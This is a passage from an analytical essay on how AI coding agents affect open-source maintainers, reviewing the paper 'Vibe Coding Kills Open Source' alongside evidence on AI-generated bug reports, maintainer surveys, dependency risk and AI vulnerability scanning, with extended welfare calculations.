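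Instructions from the user might matter more. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) describes a planned experiment in which researchers will tell agents to reuse external libraries without naming any. They will consider the choices concentrated if, at most decision points, agents choose one library more than half the time and the same library leads across two agents and two programming languages. The experiment will not compare agents with human programmers, so it could show that agents favour certain libraries but not that AI has increased concentration.

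### How people found new packages before AI

If agents considered only the most popular tenth of packages, users would lose about 54% of the value of having the full choice, according to the paper's formulas. An agent would have to make each package more than twice as useful to compensate. The paper does not report this calculation, which assumes that people without AI would have found the best package for them among all those available, though they clearly didn't.

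In *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), Shen, Sood and Weitzel report two experiments from 2023 that show how hard it was for a new package to get noticed. The first covered 622 packages that had just appeared on PyPI, the main registry for Python. Shen and colleagues asked people they knew to star 100 of them, and bought 50 extra stars for each of 25 packages within that group. The median package started with no stars and gained 20 if only acquaintances starred it, or 69 if it also got purchased stars. By October, about five months later, neither group had noticeably more downloads than the packages left alone.

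In the second experiment, a script downloaded 4,823 packages 100 times each to make them look more popular. Their median lead over 19,142 other packages stayed at 72 to 75 downloads for four months, so the higher count brought a typical package almost no new users. The averages were too noisy to rule out a large effect on a few packages.

The explanation Shen and colleagues suggest is that developers disregard stars and judge a package by its documentation, recent activity and how its maintainers respond. A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone saw the stars, because most of these packages had almost no visitors.

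Either way, the typical new package had few users to lose to agents. Agents are a bigger threat to the rare package that would have spread by word of mouth. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which tweets about a project brought it more stars, and Learner's river tool also became popular once people saw it. They also warn that fake popularity may fool agents more easily than people, since an agent can install a package without anybody examining it. They propose testing this by giving agents the same choice of packages with different star counts.

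New projects would face more competition for attention even if coding models did not favour certain packages. Developers present things they have made on the forum Hacker News in posts labelled "Show HN". *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) found that these posts rose from 823 a month in early 2022 to an average of 3,846 a month over the past year. Their share of all stories rose from 3.3% to 12.9%, which implies that the total number of stories grew by only about a fifth.

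People keep publishing new packages even though it is hard to get them noticed. Malo and colleagues found that the number of new packages on PyPI grew by 1% a year between ChatGPT's release and January 2025, and by 23% a year after that. On crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, annual growth rose from 19% to 123%. Growth also accelerated among projects that released more than one version, so abandoned first attempts don't fully explain the increase. These figures don't show that AI caused the change or that anyone uses the packages, but they are hard to square with the claim that models' preference for established packages is already discouraging newcomers.

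### When agents write the code themselves

The paper's economic model leaves out the possibility that an agent writes the code itself and imports nothing, which agents do fairly often. In the test by Ong and Vikati, custom code was the most common single answer and appeared in 12 of the 20 categories. When they asked Claude Code to add switches to turn features on and off, it built a small system instead of recommending LaunchDarkly. Amplifying found that custom code made up 21.4% of Fable's picks, compared with 11% for a model two generations earlier. Another recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, chose it 20.5% of the time on the same prompts, so the increase is not limited to Fable.

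The comparison slightly favors custom code, which can compete in every category while most tools compete in only one. Almost four-fifths of Fable's picks were existing tools, and it always chose Stripe for payments. Some of the tools that custom code replaced were paid services. An agent that builds its own alternative to one of these services may use several open-source packages, which would increase demand for them.

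Custom code may also be temporary. In 16 cases, Fable wrote its own cache, a store for data that a program needs again soon, and left a note naming Redis, a widely used database, as the eventual replacement. Amplifying calls this a deferred sale, though developers may never act on these notes.

Twist and Zhang found that only 1.3% of agents' pull requests added a dependency. This could be another sign that agents prefer to write code themselves, but they suggest instead that agents often struggle to install packages. Many pull requests are also small changes that need no new package, and the study has no comparable figure for people.

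The paper's formulas can be extended to include custom code as one more option for users and developers. If custom code is used for 21% of jobs and takes the same share of users from every package, maintainers' total reward, the number of projects started and the number of packages released would each fall by a further 21%. With 70% of the remaining users going through agents, released packages would fall by 76% instead of 70%. Users would be exactly as well off as without custom code, because the benefit of the new option equals the loss from having fewer packages.

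That exact balance depends on custom code replacing direct use of packages as well as AI-mediated use. If it replaced only AI-mediated use, maintainers who rely on direct contact with users would lose no further income, and users would gain. This seems closer to reality, since most people who let an agent write custom code would otherwise have let it use a package.

Small packages are the most exposed to replacement by agent-written code. Twist and Zhang note that JavaScript and TypeScript programmers rely heavily on very small packages, and an agent can write many of those in seconds. The user also avoids a dependency that might break later. But when someone finds a fault in a shared package, one maintainer can fix it for everybody, whereas each agent-written copy must be fixed separately. If small packages stop attracting users, fewer developers will have the chance to turn one into something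 larger.

A large package is harder to replace because much of its value comes from people finding and fixing faults over the years. The most ambitious attempt so far is the Craft suite, 12 open-source applications modelled on products such as Photoshop and Excel. Malo and colleagues counted 2.6 million lines of code after 12 days of public development, with AI credited on at least 61% of the commits. The project's own plans list nine of the applications as alpha versions and three as earlier than alpha, with a median rating of 50% ready for real work. Agents can evidently write most of a large program very quickly, but the Craft suite does not yet show that they can write one people would rely on.

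Some companies are worried enough to reconsider publishing their code. In February 2026 tldraw, which makes a digital whiteboard, proposed hiding its tests, according to Bleasel. Tests describe in detail how a program should behave, so an agent could use them to rebuild it. The founder later said the proposal was mostly a joke, and the tests stayed public. Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its source code in April.

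## What AI does to the work of maintaining a project

Developers who release a package also have to maintain it, and Koren and colleagues include that work in the sharing cost, τ, which they hold constant when they add AI to the model. This is a strong assumption, because people can use AI agents to write documentation in minutes and to send maintainers worthless bug reports just as quickly.

### If the sharing cost changes

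If 70% of users go through agents, a 70% fall in τ would cancel the effect of the lost reward on variety, and users would be as well off as before AI. In the running example, τ would fall from 10 to 3 and developers would again release 5 packages, but chosen from 7.5 projects instead of 25. The average package would be a third worse, and the agents' help would make up for the lower quality.

If τ rises instead, the losses are larger. The table shows changes relative to the market before AI, calculated from the paper's formulas with θ = 3 and an AI-mediated share of 70%. None of these cases appears in the paper.

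| Change in τ | Projects started | Packages released | Average quality | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −70% | −70% | 0% | −33% | 0% |
| −50% | −72% | −40% | −22% | −17% |
| None | −74% | −70% | −5% | −36% |
| +50% | −75% | −80% | +7% | −45% |
| +100% | −76% | −85% | +16% | −51% |

When τ rises, the number of projects started falls slightly. According to the paper's text, the number rises because γ > σ, but in the paper's own formula that condition makes the elasticity negative (−1/8 at the preferred values). A 10% rise in τ improves average quality by about 3% but removes 9% of packages. The loss of variety outweighs the gain in quality, so development costs go up and developers start about 1% fewer projects.

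A 70% fall in τ would be hard to achieve through better packaging and documentation alone. If upkeep makes up more than 30% of τ, τ would fall by less than 70% even if agents reduced the rest to zero. Upkeep is probably well over 30% of τ for a package that people use for ten years. Whether AI makes upkeep easier or harder therefore matters most.

### False security reports at cURL

The best-documented case of AI adding work is cURL, the data-transfer tool that Daniel Stenberg maintains. From April 2019 to the end of January 2026, the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who found security holes. In a post that month, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg counted 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards.

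Bad reports were common long before the surge. Stenberg's figures for the first five and a half years show 477 reports, of which 15% described real vulnerabilities and 19% ordinary bugs. The other two-thirds were mostly worthless, but the team could usually dismiss them in a few minutes. In 2025 the confirmed share dropped below 5%. By the middle of that year, about 20% of submissions were obvious "AI slop", low-quality AI output that nobody has checked. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the other reporters but that they hid it better.

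A long, well-written report about a vulnerability that doesn't exist takes much more time to refute than a crude one. According to Stenberg, three or four members of the seven-person cURL team spent half an hour each on every report, and sometimes up to three hours. Even at half an hour each, the team's time per real vulnerability would have risen from about 10 to 13 hours to at least 30 to 40, though this calculation is not Stenberg's. Some of the team had only about three hours a week for the project.

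Money probably explains much of this. The average reward had been $1,220, so a 1% chance of getting it was worth about $12, enough to justify a minute of prompting but not a day of research. Money can't be the whole explanation, though. HackerOne, which hosted the programme, compared cURL with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report volumes stayed flat or fell slightly while cURL's rose sharply. So cURL, the most famous case of AI slop in open source, was unusual, at least in 2025.

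The problem also eased quickly. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, quotes Stenberg as saying in April that the slop reports had stopped and that the project was getting more and more good reports, nearly all of them made with AI. Removing the reward may have deterred people who were only after the money, or better models may have improved the reports. The two changes came within months of each other, so cURL alone can't show which mattered more. Good reports still take time to handle, but they are worth the effort.

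Other projects had the opposite experience that spring. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. By March some were getting hundreds at once. Many of the senders couldn't answer a maintainer's follow-up questions, which suggests they hadn't found the bugs themselves.

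"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" cites cURL's 20% figure and treats the false reports as consistent with its short-run prediction that people will start more projects and leave more of them unreleased. The reports are an odd fit for that prediction, because they add to the work of maintaining an established project.

### Pull requests that nobody wants

cURL had no such trouble with pull requests, because about 200 automated checks test each one before a person has to look at it. Many projects have weaker defences. Steve Ruiz, the founder of the whiteboard company tldraw, announced in January 2026 that the project would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. In *Stay away from my trash!* (2026), Ruiz blames an influx of low-quality AI contributions, but does not object to AI as such. The tldraw team already accepted AI-written code, and Ruiz uses the tools too.

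Ruiz's objection is economic. Writing the code used to be the hard part, so a stranger who did it contributed something valuable. If an agent can write it in minutes, a maintainer who knows the project well can run the agent and get a better result. Learner calls many AI-written submissions "extractive contributions", meaning they take more effort to review than they are worth. Guido van Rossum told Learner that language models also tend to change unrelated parts of a file, which makes reviewing more tedious.

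Neither complaint is entirely new. Van Rossum recalled people who ran a spellchecker over Python's documentation and submitted the output. AI has reduced the effort of producing a contribution relative to the effort of reviewing it. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), who studied how projects regulate AI contributions, write that easier generation does not mean easier review. Six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery gave a similar warning in September 2026. Zorz reports that they accepted the quality of AI contributions may improve, but said a person still has to assess the extra volume.

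That seems right for now, though it depends on how much of the assessment maintainers can automate. cURL's checks show that they can automate quite a lot of it.

### What maintainers report

The most detailed survey is the Linux Foundation's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026), by Sam Boysel and Anni Lai. It covered 234 contributors and maintainers. Red Hat, which sells support for open-source software, sponsored it.

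| | All projects | More than 50 contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers who report more contributions | 59% | 69% |
| Estimated share of pull requests that are AI slop | 25% | 31% |

In a Linux Foundation post about the survey, Carter reports that 64% of maintainers of the larger projects said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews longer. Burnout was this group's most common concern, at 63%, compared with 60% for the quality of contributions. The sample is so small that the three-point gap could easily be chance, so the widely reported finding that burnout has overtaken quality is weak. Burnout is also an old problem. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* describes an earlier survey in which 58% of maintainers had quit a project or considered it, and 44% gave burnout as a reason.

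The slop figure also deserves caution because it is the average guess of 111 people, not a count, as Rudra (2026) points out in *Red Hat Funded a Report*. The Linux Foundation and its partners recruited respondents through newsletters and social media, which may have attracted maintainers with a grievance. A researcher could check the guess by sampling pull requests from the same projects and having reviewers grade them without knowing who or what wrote them.

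If larger projects do suffer more, this matters for the model because it gives every package the same τ. In the running example, say unwanted submissions add a total cost of 10 before AI changes anything else. If that cost is spread equally over the five released packages, τ rises from 10 to 12, and developers release 17% fewer packages but start only 2% fewer projects. If the cost instead grows in proportion to a package's users, it works like a cut in the reward from 100 to 90, and developers release 10% fewer packages and start 12% fewer projects. Users lose 7% or 8% either way. The paper considers neither case. A burden that falls on popular packages discourages newcomers more because the chance of a hit makes starting a project worthwhile.

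Many projects still have no policy on AI contributions. Rudra reports that 35% of the 119 people who answered the question said their project had a formal policy allowing AI, 10% said it banned AI contributions, and most of the rest had no policy yet. In a survey by CNCF (2026), a foundation for cloud software, more than half of respondents wanted contributors to disclose AI use every time. Disclosure would help maintainers decide how closely to read a change, but it depends on the contributors who cause problems being honest. About one in five contributors in the Linux Foundation survey never mention that they used AI.

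### Maintainers who use AI themselves

Miguel de Icaza has maintained SwiftTerm, a package for adding a text terminal to an app, for seven years. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (November 2026), he estimates that about 80% of incoming pull requests now involve AI. Early AI contributions hid symptoms and were not worth merging. Over the past year they have become roughly right, and users who would once have filed a bug report now send a detailed fix.

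De Icaza first runs these fixes through review tools from Anthropic and OpenAI instead of starting with a line-by-line reading. The tools find design flaws and rare side effects that would take hours to trace by hand. He can then tell the contributor what to change, or finish the work himself if the contributor disappears. This saves him time, but he pays for the tools himself, and a volunteer without much money may not be able to afford them.

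The SwiftTerm case is encouraging, but it concerns a specialised package with an expert in charge. De Icaza concedes that a few overstretched maintainers of a large project would find this kind of reviewing difficult. He also describes a drawback of strict rules on AI. The maintainers of Godot, a popular program for making games, rejected a tested bug fix from him because he had disclosed using AI. AI has also made it easy for his team to keep its own copy of Godot, which has 60 to 80 other improvements that the program's other users don't get.

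Ben Balter used AI agents to revive a neglected plugin for WordPress, a program for running websites. The plugin lets organisations manage documents, and the UK Ministry of Justice uses it. Balter made only four commits to it in 2024. In 2026, up to early November, the project had 756 commits, more than in any earlier year. Agents working for Balter made 478 of them, and he read every change. In *AI made open source fun again*, Balter (2026) argues that projects die when catching up takes more effort than ignoring them, and that agents have made catching up the easier option for him.

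Commits are a poor measure of upkeep, and people are more likely to write about a project that revived than one that didn't. Still, Balter's case closely fits the model's τ. His reward didn't rise, since nobody started paying him, but the work now took little enough effort to be worth doing again.

There is little large-sample evidence on maintainers' time. Respondents to the Linux Foundation survey estimated that AI cuts the time they spend writing code by 52%, and Zorz reports a saving of more than 40% for reviewing. Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the complaints about longer reviews. If 31% of pull requests are slop and all of it is extra, the queue is 45% longer than it would be without it. A 40% saving on each review would still leave maintainers spending 13% less time reviewing than before. Perhaps the savings come mainly from people reviewing code they already understand.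 They may also be partly imaginary, since the experienced developers in METR's 2025 experiment believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

*AI-assisted programming may decrease the productivity of experienced developers* found that output in open-source projects rose after GitHub Copilot became available, but warns that experienced developers may become less productive because they have more code from less experienced contributors to review and rework. The study covered autocomplete, and agents can now do some of the reviewing too. A randomised trial of how current agents affect all of a maintainer's work would be far more informative, but nobody appears to have published one.

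Some of the most useful automation is simple. Frank Wiles, who sits on the steering council of the web framework Django, writes in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world* (2026) that the project automatically closes pull requests that ignore its guidelines, with a message explaining what was wrong and how to fix it. He says this works surprisingly well. It takes maintainers almost no effort and still lets serious newcomers contribute.

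### Too much contact and too little

AI can both deprive maintainers of contact and overwhelm them with it, because different people are involved. A user who once read the documentation stops engaging with the project, while someone else, who may not even use the package, sends an agent to look for faults in it. The first change lowers the reward, π, and the second raises τ.

In the model, losing customers and receiving bad submissions make each other worse, because the number of released packages depends on π divided by τ. But each can also happen alone. Tailwind lost most of its revenue because fewer customers came, not because of bad pull requests. cURL, which doesn't sell anything through its documentation, was burdened by bad submissions instead. Evidence of AI slop is therefore not evidence for the paper's main mechanism, although news reports often present the two together.

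Slop also reduces useful contact in a way the formulas leave out, because maintainers who are tired of it close the channels through which that contact arrives. Geerling, in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, notes that GitHub now lets projects switch off pull requests, and Wiles suggests closing the issue tracker at weekends. tldraw's policy is more selective. According to AlternativeTo, it still welcomes bug reports and discussion, which preserves much of the contact described as valuable in the paper.

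Slop can also reduce the reward directly. If anyone can produce a plausible contribution with a prompt, the signal that Lerner and Tirole described becomes much weaker. Ruiz told Learner that the social practices around contributing "are just obliterated". That overstates the change for a project like SwiftTerm, but employers have reason to give a list of merged pull requests less weight than before.

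### How contributors became maintainers

Open-source projects have traditionally found new maintainers among their users. Balter's plugin survived the years when he neglected it because a stranger, Neil James, reported a fault in its sidebar in 2017. James went on from bug reports to major features and in effect became co-maintainer. He has made more than a thousand contributions. Nobody recruited him; he contacted the maintainers because he had a problem, and he learned how the software worked by helping to fix it.

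AI could interrupt this at either end. Today a user with a broken sidebar might have an agent patch a private copy and never report the fault. This is the paper's mechanism, except that the maintainer loses a future colleague instead of a sale. Or the user might submit the agent's patch without learning anything from it. Learner argues that such a contributor, who only points a tool at a project, has no reason to become someone the maintainers can trust with it. If a maintainer spends an evening explaining a design decision to that person, the effort is wasted.

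In the Linux Foundation survey, 71% of maintainers said AI makes it easier for newcomers to start contributing, but more said that newcomers now need extra mentoring than said they need less. Somewhat reassuringly, Xu and colleagues found that newcomers were as likely to stay after a project adopted an agent as before. But James took years to become indispensable, and coding agents have not been in common use long enough for anyone to know whether the newcomers of 2026 will do the same.

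The economic model can't capture this loss, because each package in it has one developer who never retires. In practice, a package can have plenty of users and a low τ and still run out of people who understand it. Agents may eventually fill that gap too. Until they do, a project that turns strangers away to save its maintainers' time may make those maintainers harder to replace.

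## What businesses stand to lose when maintainers leave

When no one is left who understands a package, the companies that use it have a problem too, and many of them don't know they use it.

### How an application comes to rest on a thousand packages

Learner traces one chain of dependencies among the more than 2,000 packages behind the *Financial Times* app. The app uses axios to fetch data, and axios depends on Babel, which translates code. Babel depends on Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, and Node depends on Python. Some of these links matter only when developers build or test the software.

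Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026) gives the best figure for an average application: 1,180 open-source components, up from 911 a year earlier. Black Duck, which sells software audits, examined 947 commercial codebases between November 2024 and October 2025 for the report. In 2015 the average was 105, according to Black Duck's *The OSSRA report*. About 64% of the components in a typical codebase are there only because another component needs them, which would leave about 425 that somebody chose. Many of the audits were done because one company was buying another, so the sample may not be typical.

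With this many packages, rare events become likely. If each package had a 0.1% chance of losing its last maintainer in a given year (an invented figure), an application with 1,180 packages would have a 69% chance that at least one of them would lose its last maintainer that year.

"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" does not model the cost of repairing existing programs when a package they use disappears. Users in its model pick one package out of many, and if that package disappears, they switch to one that suits them slightly less well. A real application needs all its packages at once, and replacing one can mean rewriting the code around it. The welfare losses calculated from the paper's formulas therefore leave out this cost.

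### Putting a value on free software

The best-known estimate of what firms gain from open source is in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. Whitacre (2024) describes their method in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*. They first used a standard formula for programming effort to estimate that rewriting the most widely used packages from scratch would cost $4.15 billion. They then multiplied the cost of each package by the number of firms using it, as if every firm had to write its own copy, and got $8.8 trillion. Firms spent $3.4 trillion on software in 2020. Adding the two amounts gives $12.2 trillion, about 3.6 times actual spending, though the study reports 3.5 times.

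The value in use is about 2,100 times the cost of writing the code once. This ratio is the number of firms that use an average dollar's worth of code, so it measures how widely firms share packages. Development costs are therefore about 0.05% of the value to firms, not far from the 0.1% that Koren and colleagues use.

The total is very uncertain. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives the study's range as $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion, depending on assumptions. By the same calculation, firms without open source would spend between 1.8 and 4.9 times as much as they do now.

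Whitacre's more basic objection is that if open source vanished, one company would write each package and sell it to the rest, rather than thousands of firms each writing their own. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou consider this case in an appendix and arrive at only $177 million, which would make the extra spending negligible. Whitacre is right that the $8.8 trillion figure rests on an unrealistic scenario. But $177 million seems far too low, since it is about 4% of the study's own estimate of the cost of writing the packages just once.

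Replacement cost is therefore better evidence of how much firms depend on open source than of what they would lose. It can overstate the loss, because a firm would not spend $1 million rewriting a package worth $100,000 to it. But the estimate also leaves out the delay and the new faults that come with rewriting.

This estimate is even less informative about what firms lose when one maintainer leaves, because the code stays behind. The Decoder's news report *Study* says that 5% of developers, nearly 3,000 people, generated 96% of the value. That is about $2.8 billion each, but firms would lose far less than that if one of them retired. The estimate also depends on the cost of programming. If AI agents halved that cost, the estimated value of open source would halve too, although firms would still use the same packages and need somebody to maintain them.

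### What happens after a maintainer stops

When a maintainer leaves, usually nothing happens at first. Learner compares the maintainer to a retired dough maker whose machines keep running for a while. Then someone finds a security flaw and nobody publishes a fix, or another package changes in an incompatible way and nobody updates the abandoned one to work with it. Black Duck describes three choices for a company in this position: maintain its own copy, switch to another package and rewrite the code that used the old one, or accept the risk.

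AI agents make it easier for a company to maintain its own copy. But if 2,100 firms each fix the same fault, agents would have to cut the effort per fix by more than 99.9% to bring the total down to that of one shared maintainer. Firms could avoid most of this duplication by sharing a new copy, but someone would have to maintain it.

Black Duck found that 93% of codebases had at least one component with no development activity for two years. LeadDev's *AI-generated abandonware is hollowing out open source* (2026) calls the findings grim and links them to the paper by Koren and colleagues. The 93% is less alarming than it sounds, because a codebase with 1,180 components would have a 93% chance of including an inactive one even if only about one component in 440 were inactive. Some small packages are also inactive because they are finished. The figure was already 91% a year earlier, so it is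 weak evidence of any effect of AI.

The same audit suggests that companies themselves cause much of the trouble. Only 7% of components were the latest version, and 41% were ten or more versions behind. In those cases maintainers had kept releasing new versions, but the companies had not installed them.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes companies that sell software products in Europe responsible for flaws in the packages they ship, including abandoned ones. Since September 2026, they have had to report actively exploited flaws, with a first notice due within 24 hours. From December 2027, they must also deal with flaws throughout a product's support period, normally at least five years, or face penalties based on their global revenue. In Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* (2026), Black Duck's Tim Mackey says suppliers should provide security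 updates for a product's whole life even if a component's maintainers stop working on it.

The worst outcome may be that someone malicious takes over. XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, had one exhausted maintainer. A stranger offered help, gained the maintainer's trust and put a backdoor (a hidden way in) into the 2024 releases. The damage was small, largely by luck, because an engineer noticed the backdoor before it had spread widely.

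The npm attacks of late 2025 show how much harm a stranger with a maintainer's permissions can do, although the maintainers in this case had not left. Attackers tricked them into giving up their passwords, then published infected versions of their packages. These versions stole more passwords and spread by themselves. Black Duck reports that a first wave in September compromised more than 500 packages, and a second in November compromised nearly 800 and leaked over 400,000 credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Black Duck does not estimate the financial cost.

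### What happened to Jazzband

Jazzband was a cooperative that looked after Python projects for more than ten years. Every member could change the code directly, so that nobody had to maintain a project alone. Projects that passed through it have more than 150 million downloads a month. On 14 March 2026, its founder, Jannis Leidel, announced that it was closing.

acervoni (2026), in *The Slopocalypse*, presents the closure as a result of AI spam. That is partly right. In the announcement, Jazzband (2026), Leidel says a flood of AI-generated submissions had made it unsafe to let every newcomer change the code. But Leidel also describes much older problems. Every transfer and every change of release permissions went through one person. People had asked whether Jazzband was sustainable as early as 2017, and Leidel told a conference in 2021 that it wasn't without serious funding. AI spam seems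 to have finished off an organisation that was already in trouble.

Jazzband's projects can continue without it. Its *Wind-Down Plan* (2026) schedules their transfer to new homes between June and December 2026, and the organisation will be archived in early 2027. Project leads take over the packages' entries on PyPI, so companies can keep installing them under the same names. Several Django projects have moved to a similar group, Django Commons, which has five administrators. In March Leidel knew of no equivalent for other tools such as pip-tools, which has 23 million downloads a month. If nobody takes over a project, its code will stay online without further updates.

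A company mainly loses staff time, because someone has to find out which of its packages came from Jazzband and who controls them now. Checking who controls them needs care, because in 2024 someone who had become a maintainer of XZ Utils planted a backdoor in it.

### Known flaws are piling up

An abandoned package used to be fairly safe if nobody bothered to look for flaws in it, but AI has made looking easier. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies and open-source organisations use its Mythos model to search important software for security holes. Anthropic has also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of the results.

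Seven months later, maintainers had fixed 217 of the flaws in the ledger, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to them, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of the reported flaws. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, the security company behind the count, divides the 217 by all 37,966 findings and gets 0.6%. This lower figure is unfair to maintainers because they can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

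Between September and November, the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. At that pace, maintainers would need more than 50 years to deal with the 4,866. They surely work faster than that, so some fixes are probably missing from the ledger or recorded late. VulnCheck also found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of security flaws, twice the number marked as fixed in the ledger. Flaws usually enter the catalogue once a fix exists, though some of the 442 may be in commercial software. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the analysis against Anthropic's figures and concludes that part of the criticism is valid and part rests on a misreading.

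Maintainers also have to read reports that don't describe real vulnerabilities. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are correct, but cURL concluded that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, though some of the 19 may have been ordinary bugs.

The exact size of the backlog is doubtful, but it is clearly growing. eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* gives an earlier count, when maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws and each fix took about two weeks. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Stenberg told Learner that AI tools are much better at finding problems than at fixing them. If the tools get better at fixing them, the backlog could shrink quickly, although somebody would still have to check and release the fixes.

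Businesses have not yet lost much from these flaws. VulnCheck knows of attackers using only two of the 442. But attackers will get models as good as Mythos, and can then find the same flaws without access to Anthropic's ledger. The backlog means that each maintainer's departure now harms businesses more, because an unfixed flaw is less likely to stay hidden, though it does not show that maintainers are leaving.

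### Are company-backed projects safer?

Koren and colleagues leave enterprise software out of their model, and the 69% share they cite for large firms covers only the market for open-source services. A bank counts towards that figure if it buys support for Linux, but not if it relies on a free date package with two maintainers and pays nobody.

Acervoni argues that projects such as Linux have paid maintainers who can absorb the extra work, while small packages deep in other people's software do not. Acervoni seems right about the extra work. Anthropic reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Both companies can assign paid staff to this work, whereas Mackey says that teams of fewer than five people maintain the vast majority of open-source projects.

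"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" is less clearly right about income for small, deeply embedded packages, which had few visitors to lose. Their maintainers are more likely to leave because the work has grown or because nobody is available to take over.

Company backing also has limits. The attackers of September 2025 broke into the accounts of maintainers at two companies, Postman and PostHog. In December 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in React, a web framework built by Meta, that let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. A sponsor can pay for a quick fix but can't guarantee that the code is safe. It can also change its plans, as Cal.com did when it closed its source code.

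A business cannot avoid small packages by choosing only large, well-funded ones, because the large ones depend on small ones too. Businesses could in principle use less open source, but in the Open Source Initiative's *The 2026 State of Open Source Report* (2026), fewer than 2% of organisations had reduced their use over the past year. LeadDev advises engineering managers to check whether a project depends on a single person before they adopt it. That is sensible, but in most companies the check would miss the nearly two-thirds of packages that nobody there decided to adopt.

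## How much income must survive

Theorem 3 assumes that maintainers gain nothing from a user who goes through an agent. Many will gain something, because some have salaries or support contracts that don't depend on anyone reading the documentation. In Theorem 4, Koren and colleagues don't specify the source of income, and calculate how far the reward per user can fall before developers start fewer projects than they did before AI. If 70% of users go through agents, it can fall by 11%.

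### Where the 11% comes from

The paper's appendix has no proof of Theorem 4, but the theorem follows from the formula for entry. At the preferred values, entry responds 3.33 times as strongly to the reward as to productivity, so a 1% gain in productivity makes up for a 0.3% fall in the reward. For larger changes, the reward can fall to u^(−0.3) times its old level. With u = (1 − v)^(−1/θ) and θ = 3, that is (1 − v)^0.1. The general version is:

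Reward after AI ÷ reward before AI ≥ (1 − v)^ω

ω = (1/θ) ÷ (1/β + 1/σ − 1/γ)

The second bracket is 3.33, which makes ω equal to 0.1. At v = 0.7, the limit is 0.3^0.1, or 0.887, so the reward can fall by at most 11.3%.

This is close to the 12.5% that agents cut from the cost of developing a project, because the reward and the development cost must fall by the same percentage to keep the number of projects started unchanged. That number is proportional to the reward divided by the development cost. The two percentages differ slightly because a lower reward supports fewer released packages, which makes development a little more expensive and offsets about one percentage point of the saving. In the running example, the total reward falls from 100 to 88.7 and the development cost from 2 to 1.77. Developers still start 25 projects, but they release 4.4 instead of 5.

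The saving is small because packages are only a third of what goes into new software, and the model holds the cost of labour constant. If that cost also fell by a third, as the results of Demirer and colleagues roughly imply, the reward could fall by 30%. (The paper does not report this case.)

### Income that depends on use and income that doesn't

To apply the bound to real maintainers, Koren and colleagues divide the reward into two parts. A share α comes from sources that don't depend on how people use the package, such as a foundation grant. The rest depends on use. When a user switches to an agent, the maintainer loses a fraction ρ, called the vibe discount, of the use-dependent reward from that user.

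Reward after AI ÷ reward before AI = 1 − (1 − α) × ρ × v

Suppose that 40% of a maintainer's income does not depend on use, and that each AI-mediated user brings in half as much as a direct user. At v = 0.7, the maintainer loses 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 21%, of their income. This loss is mild compared with Tailwind's but nearly twice the limit in Theorem 4.

Keeping the loss within 11.3% requires (1 − α) × ρ to be at most 0.113 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.16. If all income depends on use, AI-mediated users must bring in at least 84% of what direct users do. If AI-mediated users bring in nothing, at least 84% of income must come from sources unrelated to use. The two figures are equal because a protected dollar counts the same in the formula however it is protected. It is a little easier to imagine a mix, in which half of income is independent of use and AI-mediated users bring in at least 68% of what direct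 users do.

The second 84% is a share of income before AI. Once most of the income from direct users has gone, the protected part would make up about 95% of what is left. The 84% is also different from the amount of new money a maintainer would need. A maintainer who used to depend entirely on direct users would keep 30% of their earlier income and need another 59% from elsewhere to reach 89%. The new money would then be about two-thirds of the maintainer's income. Neither calculation is in the paper.

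### Keeping users as well off

At the lowest reward that Theorem 4 allows, users would be 44% better off than before AI. The theorem therefore asks for far more than protecting users from harm. Koren and colleagues do not work out how far the reward could fall before users lost out, but their formulas give a short answer. User welfare is proportional to

(u × reward^(1/σ))^(γ/(γ − β))

so it holds steady when the gain in u exactly offsets the loss of variety inside the bracket. This happens when the reward falls to (1 − v)^(σ/θ) of its old level. At the preferred values σ/θ is one half, and the square root of 0.3 is 0.55. The reward could therefore fall by 45%, about four times as much as under Theorem 4.

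AI-mediated users would therefore need to bring in only about 35% of what direct users do, or 35% of income would have to be independent of use. In the running example, developers would start 13.7 projects and release 2.7 of them. Users would have 45% fewer packages to choose from, but an agent would make each one 49% more useful, and the two effects would cancel.

Average quality and the development cost would also be the same as before AI. Developers build with the same packages as everyone else, so if the stock is as useful as before, building from it costs the same. β drops out of the condition because there is no change for the feedback loop to magnify.

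### The threshold σ/θ

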